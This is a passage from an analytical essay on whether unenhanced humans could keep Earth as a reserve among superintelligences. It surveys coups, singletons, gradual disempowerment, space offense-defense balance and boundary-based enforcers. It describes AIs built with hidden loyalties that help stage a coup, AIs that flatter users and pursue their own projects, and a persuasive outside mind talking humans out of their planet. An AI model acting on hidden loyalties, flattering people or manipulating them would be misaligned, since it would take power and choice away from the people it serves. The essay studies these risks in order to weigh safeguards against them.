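- A few people could keep the best AIs for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

In one of the report's scenarios, the United States puts all its advanced AI development into a single project. The director replaces the researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and they build hidden loyalties into every later system, including the army's robots. No outsider is capable enough to detect these loyalties. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the robots surround the White House and the director declares himself head of state. He would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

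Solving alignment would not prevent this, because the AIs in the scenario do what the director wants. Forethought proposes spreading power and having AIs refuse illegal orders. It recommends that several companies supply military AI, that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup, and that governments avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

These remedies conflict with a simple reading of Burnham's principle. An AI that refuses a president's illegal order is, at that moment, outside the president's control. Supporters of human control can reply that they mean control by many people under the law, which is a better but more complicated principle. The AI would have to decide what the law required, perhaps in a crisis when courts and officials disagreed. Forethought accepts that this would be difficult, and that a powerful leader might remove many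 of the safeguards on the way to a coup.

If an enforcer were designed to act on its own good values instead of taking orders, no general could turn it against the public, but the people who built it could still make it secretly loyal to themselves. They would then control the Earth and probably everything else, and no rival of equal ability would exist to discover the secret loyalty. An enforcer is about the most centralised AI project possible, so the danger of a coup counts at least as strongly against a machine guardian as against human control.

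Who controls the AI matters even more under a rival to Pettit's theory, proposed by the philosopher Niko Kolodny. As Pettit explains, Kolodny thinks people mainly object to being set beneath other human beings. He considers it a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state, though a person can be inferior to the officials who run it. If the same applies to machines, an enforcer that answered to nobody would make no one inferior, while one that obeyed a small committee would set everyone else beneath the committee's members, though Pettit would object to both.

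### A reserve without a guardian

A worldwide prohibition would protect unenhanced humans by ensuring they had no superintelligent neighbours. As with Goertzel's nanny, the reserve would include people who would rather leave it. The prohibition would also have to hold for a very long time, and even with a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would probably not last a thousand years.

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for something less permanent, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would give people time to decide whether they wanted a guardian and how to build one. Goertzel hoped his nanny would also give people time, but the prohibition would do so without first putting a machine in charge. Once the prohibition ended, the Earth would need some other protection. Hibbard's regulators could help while AI companies were subject to human governments, but they would have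 no authority over a civilisation that had left the Solar System.

Human control would be a weaker protection than it sounds, because some of the outsiders might be human. Burnham's principle that humans must stay in control does not specify whether people who have moved onto computers, and now think a thousand times faster, still count as human. If they do count, a few of them could command a fleet of superintelligent warships without breaking the rule, and the farmers on Earth would have as much to fear from the fleet as if the ships commanded themselves.

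## Would a human reserve survive without a single enforcer?

The owners of such a fleet could be dangerous without being hostile. They might only want to keep up with their own rivals, and decide that they could no longer leave a good planet unused. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued for a singleton because of this kind of competitive pressure. He was concerned with everything people value, not with a reserve in particular, but unenhanced humans would be about the least competitive people in the Solar System, so they would feel the pressure first.

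### How competition could eliminate what people value

Bostrom describes two bad futures that require no war or accident. In one, people who have uploaded their minds to computers find it cheaper to buy thinking than to do it themselves. They rent arithmetic from one company and language from another, and finally hire an executive module to run their lives. Those who still prefer to think for themselves lose business to those who don't. The result could be a very rich society with nobody conscious in it. In the other future, everyone is conscious, but people who do nothing except dull, intense work outcompete everyone else, until play, friendship and conversation disappear.

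He calls agents who stay conscious and do things for their own sake "eudaemonic". Humans can live this way because their desires don't match what evolution now favours. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and very few people do. Children also take many years to grow up, so for a long time the economy has grown faster than the population. But a digital mind could copy itself almost instantly. Even a civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than such a population could grow, so average income would fall until people had nothing to spare for hobbies.

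Play might survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubts it, because a mind that can let an auditor inspect it can prove its abilities with fewer resources. He also doesn't think anyone could stop ruthless competitors from appearing. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it got them ahead.

He therefore proposes changing the incentives. A government could tax the outsourcing of thought, subsidise eudaemonic minds, restrict what other agents may own, and ban the most dangerous kinds of agent. A free market might not preserve eudaemonic life on its own, because powerful agents might steal, values might drift over the generations, and each person who wanted it preserved would be tempted to let others pay.

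If only one country or planet adopts such a policy, it produces less than it could, so neighbours who put everything into growth overtake it. The taxes stop selection inside its borders, but not between it and its neighbours. Eventually it becomes marginal, dies out, or drops the policy to save itself, and it may drop the policy well in advance if it foresees this. A singleton avoids the problem because it has no outside competitors. Bostrom does not claim that competition will favour the wrong agents, but he does claim that if it does, only a singleton could control it.

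Bostrom considers one way round this. In a general war over resources, the alliances would probably be mixed, and advanced minds might be able to prove a permanent commitment to one side. Some eudaemonic agents could then negotiate a place in the winning alliance and be permanently safe. Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour, and points out that a permanent alliance able to enforce basic laws on its members would itself be a kind of singleton. Unenhanced humans would also have little to offer an alliance and no way to prove that they would stay loyal.

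### Losing everything and losing a share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may remain as numerous as before but hold a shrinking share of a growing total. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up stars and planets that could have supported better lives. But someone who wants only the Earth would be content with it. His argument therefore supports governing the galaxy much more strongly than guarding a reserve, unless a group whose share becomes small enough eventually loses it entirely.

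Suppose the reserve and the outsiders start with economies of equal size, and the reserve's grows at 2% a year while the outsiders' grows at 30%. After 50 years the reserve's economy is 2.7 times as large, and its people may never have lived so well. The outside economy has grown about 500,000-fold, so the reserve holds about 0.0005% of the total, even though nobody has taken anything from it. If the reserve then spent a tenth of its income on defence and the outsiders spent a thousandth of theirs on attack, the outsiders would outspend it by about 1,850 to one.

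Small powers sometimes hold out against rich ones. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi cites North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but which has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. But in the example, the reserve's economy would fall to a twentieth the size of its neighbour's in a little over 12 years, and by year 50 the neighbour's would be 185,000 times the size of the reserve's.

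The share at which defence fails depends on how much cheaper defence is than attack. If both sides spend the same fraction of their income, a defence a thousand times cheaper than attack would protect the reserve for about 28 years, and one a million times cheaper for about 57. Any fixed cost advantage eventually runs out if the attacker's income keeps growing faster than the defender's.

The gap cannot last very long, however. An economy that started with humanity's current energy use and increased it by 30% a year would need the Sun's entire output within 120 years. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth catches. That ratio would put the reserve at a terrible disadvantage, but outsiders who stayed in the Solar System could not get far beyond it by collecting more energy.

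The outsiders also have less to gain from taking the Earth as it becomes a smaller part of what they own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a formal condition for when AIs that care nothing for humans would leave them a share of resources. Let x be the share humans need, θ the fraction of their full output that the AIs could produce without human help, and γ the fraction that humans could destroy in a conflict. The AIs will agree to leave humans that share only if

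x < (1 − θ) + γ.

A reserve that sold the outsiders nothing they needed would have θ equal to 1, so its people would have to be able to destroy more than they kept. If they kept only the sunlight that falls on the Earth, x would be less than half a billionth, so a modest deterrent might be enough. But γ is a fraction of the outsiders' output, so the damage humans could do would have to grow as fast as the outsiders' productivity, and Mohseni assumes that it won't. The humans' weapons would also have to survive a surprise attack by a much more intelligent enemy.

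### Losing influence without an attack

A reserve might also lose its independence even if nobody crossed its border. Jan Kulveit and other AI researchers argued in 2025 that humanity as a whole could lose control in this way, which they called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post on the argument, explains that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests mostly because people are useful to them. Once AIs can do the thinking, those systems would probably serve people less well. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what workers want.

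*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and his colleagues, accepts that wages would disappear but not that humans would become poor. Some humans would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AIs whether they were about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to coordinate to prevent it. If AIs were aligned, it is more likely that a few humans would gain extreme power. The reply rates scenarios in which every human loses power despite alignment about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

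Owning part of the outside economy would make a large difference in the growth example. If the reserve had put 1% of its starting wealth into the outside economy and reinvested all the returns, it would own about 1% of everything after 50 years instead of 0.0005%. This assumes that the outsiders sell shares in their fastest-growing businesses and honour the claims of shareholders who can't enforce them, so it depends on the protection Hanson expects from property law. Only the residents who held the shares would benefit.

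The same reply then makes the best case it can for the other side. In a world with about 20 frontier AI companies and several rival blocs, customers might prefer AIs that flattered them and played down the danger. People might come to think it rude to object when an AI spent resources on its own pointless projects. Careful people would either use the same AIs to keep up or own a shrinking share of the economy. This could happen without anyone seizing power, though it requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned.

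Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and resist. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would slide smoothly into irrelevance. But people can resist fiercely and still lose, and a frightened public might demand a single powerful guardian.

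A reserve that kept powerful AI out would have one defence that the rest of humanity lacks, because its farms, courts and schools would still need people and its government would still need their consent. The danger would come from the outside institutions that protected it, such as the treaty, the investment fund or the enforcer, because they would not need humans for anything. A border guard would not help if the residents invited the AIs in, since every step would be voluntary.

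### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more farmers, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

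Any one of three conditions could prevent this from happening again, in Assadi's view: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each group could ignore its competitors. The chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

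Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, provided nothing destroys humanity first. To lower that minimum to 1%, they would have to be about 78% sure of each condition. Avoiding an evolutionary future would not be enough to secure a reserve, because even without competitive pressure, decision-makers could choose to use the Earth for something else.

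States might create a world government by gradually giving up power, or one country might conquer the rest after a sudden burst of growth. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% in the industrial revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar jump taking a country from 15% to 95%. Such a government would carry the dangers of a bad singleton, and even if it lasted a million years, that would be a small part of the time the Earth has left.

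To protect a reserve, a world government would have to control even people who had travelled far away. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws, including a law to give their descendants the same desire. A government could delay settling space until it knew how to do this. If one of the laws protected the Earth, the reserve might need hardly any guards, but someone would have to decide what the colonists were allowed to want.

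Coordination without a government works well in some places. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them, then moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. But each fisher gained from the arrangement, whereas the outsiders would be protecting a planet that most of them never used.

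Weak enforcement might be enough to protect a human reserve. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which some leave humans a share of resources and others, the greedy ones, keep everything. AIs that keep more spread faster, so the greedy ones spread only if their expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection times the fraction of resources they lose when caught, is smaller than the share the others give up. If that share were the Earth's three millionths of the Solar System's mass, and monitors caught one violator in a hundred and took 1% of what it owned, the expected penalty would be 100 millionths, more than 30 times what was needed. Even if the monitors came from the same population and the greedy ones never reported anybody, the greedy AIs would take over only after they had reached 97% of the population.

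This result is encouraging for a time when the outsiders have the whole Solar System, but much less so at the start, when almost everything they can reach is on Earth. If the reserve took up half of the resources within their reach, the expected penalty would have to exceed half of everything a violator owned. Catching 70% of violators and taking 70% of their property would fall just short, at 49%. Penalties also come after the crime, so they could discourage greed in general and still fail to stop a single attack that destroyed the only planet with humans on it.

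A treaty would also be difficult because a power that is growing stronger cannot easily promise to keep to today's terms. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so to avoid a war they agree that it will get 60% of the disputed land. The extra land makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from asking for more. A reserve whose neighbours grew 15 times as fast would face this problem every year. Mohseni concludes that humans should build whatever will bind AIs to future terms while humans can still stop the AIs from becoming independent.

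Assadi discusses a "treaty bot" that the parties would build together to enforce their agreement. Each party would have to be sure that the others had not tampered with it. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that secretly passed fakes but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program would accept an object containing very little nuclear material. Humans building a treaty bot with superintelligences would have to check the work of much better programmers. AIs might be able to verify one another's code, but Assadi points out that if they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

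If coordination succeeded, a treaty strong enough to protect the Earth for ever would probably count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But no one member of the alliance could abolish the reserve by changing its mind, as a single enforcer could.

### Whether attack or defence would win

The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. They kept their way of life long after farmers had taken most good land on the continents, because nobody had ships that could reach them. British colonisation later reduced one group, the Great Andamanese, from several thousand people to a few dozen. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering, and the Indian government forbids anyone to approach. India is a strong guardian without being a singleton, but it does not have to fight for the island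 because no other country wants it.

In space, distance might protect a reserve as the sea once protected islands. In a talk on intergalactic war, Rob Wiblin explains the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of how two civilisations would fight if each controlled a whole galaxy and had reached the limits of technology. The most frightening weapon is a laser powered by every star in a galaxy, which could deliver 10^35 watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so the laser could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second, with no warning. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, the attacker sees where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it will miss anything that has changed course in the meantime.

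Missiles can steer, but one travelling at 90% of the speed of light could give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push would send it into empty space. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion fleet must carry its braking fuel the whole way, because it has to slow down on arrival. So a civilisation spread over billions of habitats on random orbits would be extremely hard to destroy, and Millidge says attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

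A reserve on Earth could not disperse like a fog. Anyone can calculate the planet's position far into the future, and Wiblin describes a civilisation confined to such a place as maximally vulnerable. The most likely attackers would also be much closer than another galaxy. Sunlight reaches the Earth in about eight minutes, so machines around the Sun would have a nearly current view of their target. If they could focus all the Sun's light on the Earth, they would kill everyone on the surface almost at once and blow the planet apart in about a week.

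Cruder weapons would work too. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* notes that the Earth's strong gravity speeds up any meteor launched at it. From gravity alone, a rock falling from far away gains about 15 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. So the gravity that might deter miners would help anyone who only wanted to destroy things. The article still predicts that a war between planets would do everyone more harm than good, but partly because colonies on Mars and the asteroids would be fragile too. Superintelligences scattered across the Solar System would be less vulnerable and therefore hard to punish.

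Evidence from closer to the present is mixed. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman thinks advances in weapons, mobility and tracking currently favour attackers in space, though better defensive technology and more information sharing could offset this. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a massive shift towards attack to predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. Expensive oil gave people a reason to find more and use less, and frequent attacks likewise give them a reason to spend more on defence. But a reserve with 0.0005% of the world's wealth would have very little to spend.

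Technology alone may not settle the matter. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes how castles favoured defenders for much of the Middle Ages. Cannon helped end this advantage, but only once states had developed the political, social and economic systems to produce and sustain them. The balance between a reserve and its neighbours would similarly depend on how well the outsiders could organise an attack, and on whether any of them would help defend the reserve.

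A guardian that was only one power among many could provide that help. Bostrom's argument implies that it would fall behind its rivals, but the gap might be small. If guarding the Earth cut its growth from 30% a year to 29.7%, it would be about a quarter smaller than an otherwise identical rival after 120 years. By then, growth at that rate would have used up the Sun's output. Wiblin expects that once civilisations have settled the available space, most of them will be too hard to dislodge for conquest to be worthwhile. If so, the guardian would have to keep up only until then.

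Most of the disagreement would end if someone could work out how the resources needed to destroy a planet on a known orbit compare with those needed to defend it, when both sides have the best possible technology and the attackers live in the same Solar System. If attack takes R times the resources of defence, a guardian can hold off everyone else combined with a share of all resources just above 1/(1 + R). If R were 1,000, a guardian with 0.1% would be enough, and a dozen independent powers could each protect a planet of their own. If R were 10, the guardian would need about 9%. The Earth could defend itself using only the sunlight that reaches it if R were above two billion. But if defence took ten times the resources of attack, the guardian would need 91% of all resources, which would make it a singleton whether or not anyone wanted one.

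## What the enforcer would have to value

The people on Earth would depend on what the enforcer wanted, whether it held 0.1% of all resources or 91%. An order to keep the Earth for humans would leave it most of the hard decisions, such as who counts as human, what counts as an attack, and what to do when the residents disagree. Writers have suggested three goals that might settle these: preventing anyone from doing anything to anyone against their will, protecting boundaries, and doing what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Whether anyone could reliably give an AI such a goal is a separate problem.

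### Consent

Consent is the simplest of the three, and the Sysop's rule against changing people without their permission was a version of it. An enforcer that followed it would not need a theory of the good life. It could let a farmer die at 90 and a neighbour live for ever, if that was what each wanted.

People often agree to things because they have the facts wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. A similar mistake about what to ask of a superintelligence could kill him. Yudkowsky also imagines a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred tells it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred.

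Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, but that such consent would not reliably protect the AI. A company could design minds that agree to anything, or one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its consenting copies formed a vast exploited underclass.

### Boundaries

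The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define a boundary precisely enough for a machine to recognise one. His examples in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. Each separates the inside of a living system from everything else, so that the outside affects the inside mostly through the boundary. Light, for instance, affects your brain through your eyes. Statisticians use the term Markov blanket for something that separates two sets of variables in this way.

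Critch treats time as a series of steps, and divides the whole world at each step t into four parts:

- Vₜ is the inside of the system, which he calls the viscera.
- Aₜ is the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls, such as a person's hands and voice.
- Pₜ is the passive boundary, which the surroundings mostly control, such as the retina.
- Eₜ is the environment, meaning everything else.

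He then defines infiltration, the flow of influence that gets in without going through the boundary, as

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)).

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible complete histories of the world. Mut(X; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y given Z, or how much learning Y would help someone predict X if they already knew Z. Agg combines the results for all the time steps into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is therefore high if the outside world helps predict what a person will think and do next, even for someone who already knows everything about the person's mind, body and senses.

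Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in another room. If a hidden device sets one of your brain cells according to the result, the infiltration at that step is one bit. If the device gets the result wrong 11% of the time, the infiltration is about half a bit. If you see the coin land, the infiltration is zero, because the result is already in your eyes by the time it reaches your brain.

A matching formula measures exfiltration, the flow in the other direction:

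Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)).

Leakage out of a person would be high if somebody could read their thoughts without their expressing them. A boundary is perfect when leakage in both directions is zero, but no real boundary is perfect, since viruses get in and brain waves leak out.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration into a human. That can't be quite right as a measure of harm, because the formula counts bits of information rather than damage. A device that stops your heart if a coin lands heads lets in one bit, while stray radio noise that harmlessly nudges a thousand brain cells might let in a thousand. If the device stopped your heart in every history that φ allows, the infiltration would be zero, because the outside would provide no new information.

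In Critch's account, a living system also follows a decision rule, which determines its next state and action from its present state and perceptions, and which tends to keep the system going. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but this isn't a violation if Bailey's own decision rule led Bailey to open up. The idea is close to consent, but it also applies to creatures that cannot talk.

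He also suspects that very different living systems tend to arrive at rules for respecting boundaries, because ideas such as information and causation mean much the same to all of them. He calls this speculation, though he thinks it could lead to a theorem. If he is right, it would be very useful for guarding a reserve, because an alien mind with no feeling for human life might still understand where it was not supposed to go.

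### Dalrymple's night watchman

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, would like to build an enforcer on this idea. *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* collects his statements about it ("MVP" is software jargon for the smallest product that works). He wants a "night watchman" that is a singleton in Bostrom's sense but only guarantees its citizens a basic level of security. Its citizens might include AIs. He gives it a goal that amounts to maximising

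U = the minimum, over all citizens i, of bᵢ and sᵢ,

where bᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundaries and negative if somebody does, and sᵢ is zero if the citizen has a baseline amount of natural resources and negative if they have less. U can never be above zero. Once everyone is safe and supplied, the watchman has nothing more to gain, which gives it no reason to start improving people's lives for them.

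However, using the minimum means that if one citizen were stuck at −10, the watchman would have no reason to keep a billion others from falling to −9. A designer could fix this by having it look at the second worst-off citizen next, then the third, and so on.

Dalrymple's reason for optimism is that safety may need only a small part of human values. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that there is some set of features, simple enough for people to understand, that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely if an AI kept them all near zero. He pointed out that laws have greatly reduced the amount of harm people do, although no legal code describes everything people value. (He has since said that a later research programme, Safeguarded AI, makes much of this draft out of date.)

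By Dalrymple's account, a guardian with such limited values could stop people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 conversation, he agrees that designers would have to specify clean air and water separately. He also points out that a patient may want a surgeon to cut through their skin, and an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon unless it understood how people give permission. Critch hopes to work out general "boundary protocols" for this, but Dalrymple didn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

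*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* objects that any finite list of prohibitions, including one against interfering with other people's boundaries, could still lead to a dystopia. This is a serious worry for a permanent arrangement, but Dalrymple mostly had a temporary one in mind. As *safety first* quotes him, specifying the absence of catastrophe would buy humanity time to work on the harder problem of extrapolated volition. People who want the Earth reserved for humans forever would need a short list that stays good enough, or would eventually have to replace it with something better.

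### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what somebody would choose if they were not mistaken, so Fred's volition is to have box B. In 2004 he proposed that the AI work out the volition of humankind as a whole. It would model what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

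He described three ways the modelling could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when your decision could go either way. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only while you don't have one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake.

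Later in the same essay he partly took these rules back. He decided that extrapolated volition should only be the starting point, to find out what sort of AI people would want. He also thought that fixed rules about compromise might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. If people would rather have no such AI, it would replace itself or shut down.

This protects a reserve much less than it might appear to. Yudkowsky thought that something about the far future was bound to horrify people today, as the United States of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. His list of possible shocks includes the end of private property and the uploading of everyone "whether they like it or not". A wiser humanity might want either of these, and uploading everyone would leave the reserve empty.

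### A resident who wants to change and stay

A woman on the reserve might want to make her mind ten times as fast and also keep her house. If only consent matters, she may do both. One fast thinker does no harm, but if 1% of the remaining unenhanced residents did the same each year and nobody replaced them, their number would halve in 69 years. The reserve could lose its unenhanced humans through their own free choices, as Yudkowsky's refuge could.

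The founders could prevent this by making everyone who arrives promise to leave if they enhance themselves. Holding the woman to a promise she now regrets is compatible with a rule of consent if earlier consent outweighs later refusal. But people born on the reserve would never have made that promise.

Appealing to boundaries gives two answers in this case. The enforcer would have to interfere with her body to stop her, or enter her home to evict her. The reserve has a boundary too, but she is already inside it, and Critch's formula does not rank a community's boundary above or below a person's. One reader of Dalrymple's conversation suggested that some boundaries, such as those of property and municipalities, have to be chosen, and vary with culture and local law. The reserve's boundary would be one of these, so someone would have to write a rule about who may live there, which could not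 be derived from the mathematics.

If the AI followed extrapolated volition, the result could go either way. Her neighbours might have a strong, settled objection to enhanced minds on the Earth, and forbidding one specific thing would take relatively little agreement. Or a better-informed humanity might find the objection petty. The AI might also refuse for her own sake, if it predicted that she would bitterly regret the change. All of these could be wise decisions, but she couldn't find out in advance which one the AI would make, and neither could a neighbour who had moved to the reserve to get away from people like her.

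### A child born on the reserve

A newborn baby cannot consent to a vaccination or to growing up. A guardian that took consent literally would have to forbid most of what parents do. If it let parents decide for their children, it would have to decide how far their authority extended, since some parents might want to give a baby a faster mind and others might want to make sure it never wished to leave.

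The formal account of boundaries does not specify when a child becomes a separate system. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Dalrymple's conversation, and also asked how much alcohol you can give someone before it violates their boundaries. Critch's definition also covers bacteria, so it isn't enough to determine who should be a citizen. Dalrymple's baseline of resources would at least protect a baby whose parents never touched or fed it.

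Upbringing is a harder problem. Suppose a community tells its children that nothing exists beyond the sky. The lie reaches them through their ears, so the infiltration is zero, and they have enough to eat. They are free to leave, but it will never occur to them to ask. An enforcer that protected only boundaries and supplies would have no reason to tell them the truth.

Yudkowsky's approach does best here. He pointed out that a six-month-old baby does not wish to become an adult human. The expectation that it will become one exists only in its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes alone might turn it into a "super-infant". He expected most people's extrapolated wishes to rule this out, and thought they might require every child to grow into something like an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next. Those wishes would probably also include children knowing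 about the sky. He admitted that the civilisation of the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with super-infants, in which case the AI would presumably allow them.

### Someone who builds a mind that can suffer

The Sysop would have stopped anyone on Earth from building a mind to torment it. An enforcer that relied on consent alone would have difficulty doing this, because a mind cannot refuse to come into existence, and its maker could design it to approve afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if they would approve of being created. This rule is sensible, but it is about welfare and can't be derived from consent.

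Boundaries do even worse at protecting the mind. If it runs on a computer in its maker's cellar, the guardian has to cross the maker's boundary to find it. If it counts as a citizen, its own boundary would protect it from later tampering, but not from constant pain that its maker built in. Like the cancer patient's, that pain comes from inside. The mind might not even have a boundary against its maker. Dalrymple's interviewer remarks that other agents are sovereign only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state, and that the idea fails once you can scan and simulate them. A programmer with a complete copy of the mind's code could do both.

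Inspection can leave people some privacy. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to monitor private computers that could house minds, and they suggest sending in a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and erases its memory of the visit. Its code could be public so that everyone could check what it did. This seems much better than a guardian that remembers everything, but a strict protector of boundaries would still have to forbid it because it is an inspection.

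Extrapolated volition would probably give the right answer, since most people dislike cruelty and would dislike it more if they understood what was happening in the cellar. But the suffering mind would get help only because humans cared about it. Yudkowsky would start from the billions of humans now alive and let their volitions decide whether to extend citizenship to anyone else (his example is chimpanzees). If those humans did not care about digital minds, the mind in the cellar would have no say.

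### An outsider with a good argument

In the last case, an outside mind wants the Earth and asks for it without threatening anybody. It talks to the residents for as long as they will listen, and eventually they vote to hand the planet over.

An enforcer that respected consent would let humans give up the Earth if they were persuaded to. Over a long enough time this would be the likely result, because humans could be asked again after each refusal, while an agreement would probably be final. If each generation of 30 years had a 1% chance of being persuaded, the chance that humans would still have the Earth after 10,000 years would be about 3.5%.

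The formula for infiltration doesn't help either, because words arrive through the ears. A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses does little good if that is all the attacker needs. People don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out such weaknesses. The same reader thought that the only responsible course near a superintelligence that didn't filter what it told you might be to go "completely blind for a very long time". The residents could cut off all communication, but they would then know very little about the neighbours they feared.

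Bostrom and Shulman suggest milder protections, such as stricter standards for informed consent and personal guardian AIs that sit between people and very persuasive systems. For changes to digital minds, they suggest letting a copy saved before the change see its effects and veto it. A reserve could similarly require the agreement of residents who had never spoken to the outsider. For all of these protections, the enforcer has to judge which influences are legitimate, and someone has to decide where the limit falls between an advertisement and mind control.

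Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, gives an example of why the vote might not count. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other great powers parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman thinks nobody today should honour such a treaty, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. Residents who sold the Earth might understand its value much better, but they would still be selling their descendants' home.

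Neyman proposes a guardian that keeps the peace between countries and blocks premature claims to space and underhand bargaining. A commenter thought propaganda would be harder to police than the rest, because the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is ambiguous and a slight error in drawing it might become permanent.

Extrapolated volition seems well suited to this case. The AI would ask whether the residents would still agree to the sale if they saw through every trick, and it would block the sale if they would regret it. But the outsider might be right that the Earth should go to someone else, and the residents might accept its argument if they thought clearly enough. The AI could then give the Earth away without waiting for the outsider to ask, against the present wishes of everyone living there.

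### The claims of those outside

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) provides the materials for a strong argument of this kind. It defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and describes nine ways in which digital minds might become one. Such minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of life into one. They might need no housing or medicine. Evolution may have made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because an animal can lose everything in a few moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from one meal. Designers could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as the worst pains. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

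If digital minds each needed 20 watts, like a human brain, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power a million of them for every human on the reserve.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single mind that benefits more from resources than any human with a large group of minds that outweighs humans by its numbers. Someone might think that a being with far greater needs than a human should have priority, and still deny that a million small benefits can add up to a reason for taking a person's home.

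Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing everything:

- All resources go to humans.
- All resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible no matter whose it is, would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that 0.01% of it would be a fortune. Both sides therefore have good reason to agree on the split before either knows whether it will get its way.

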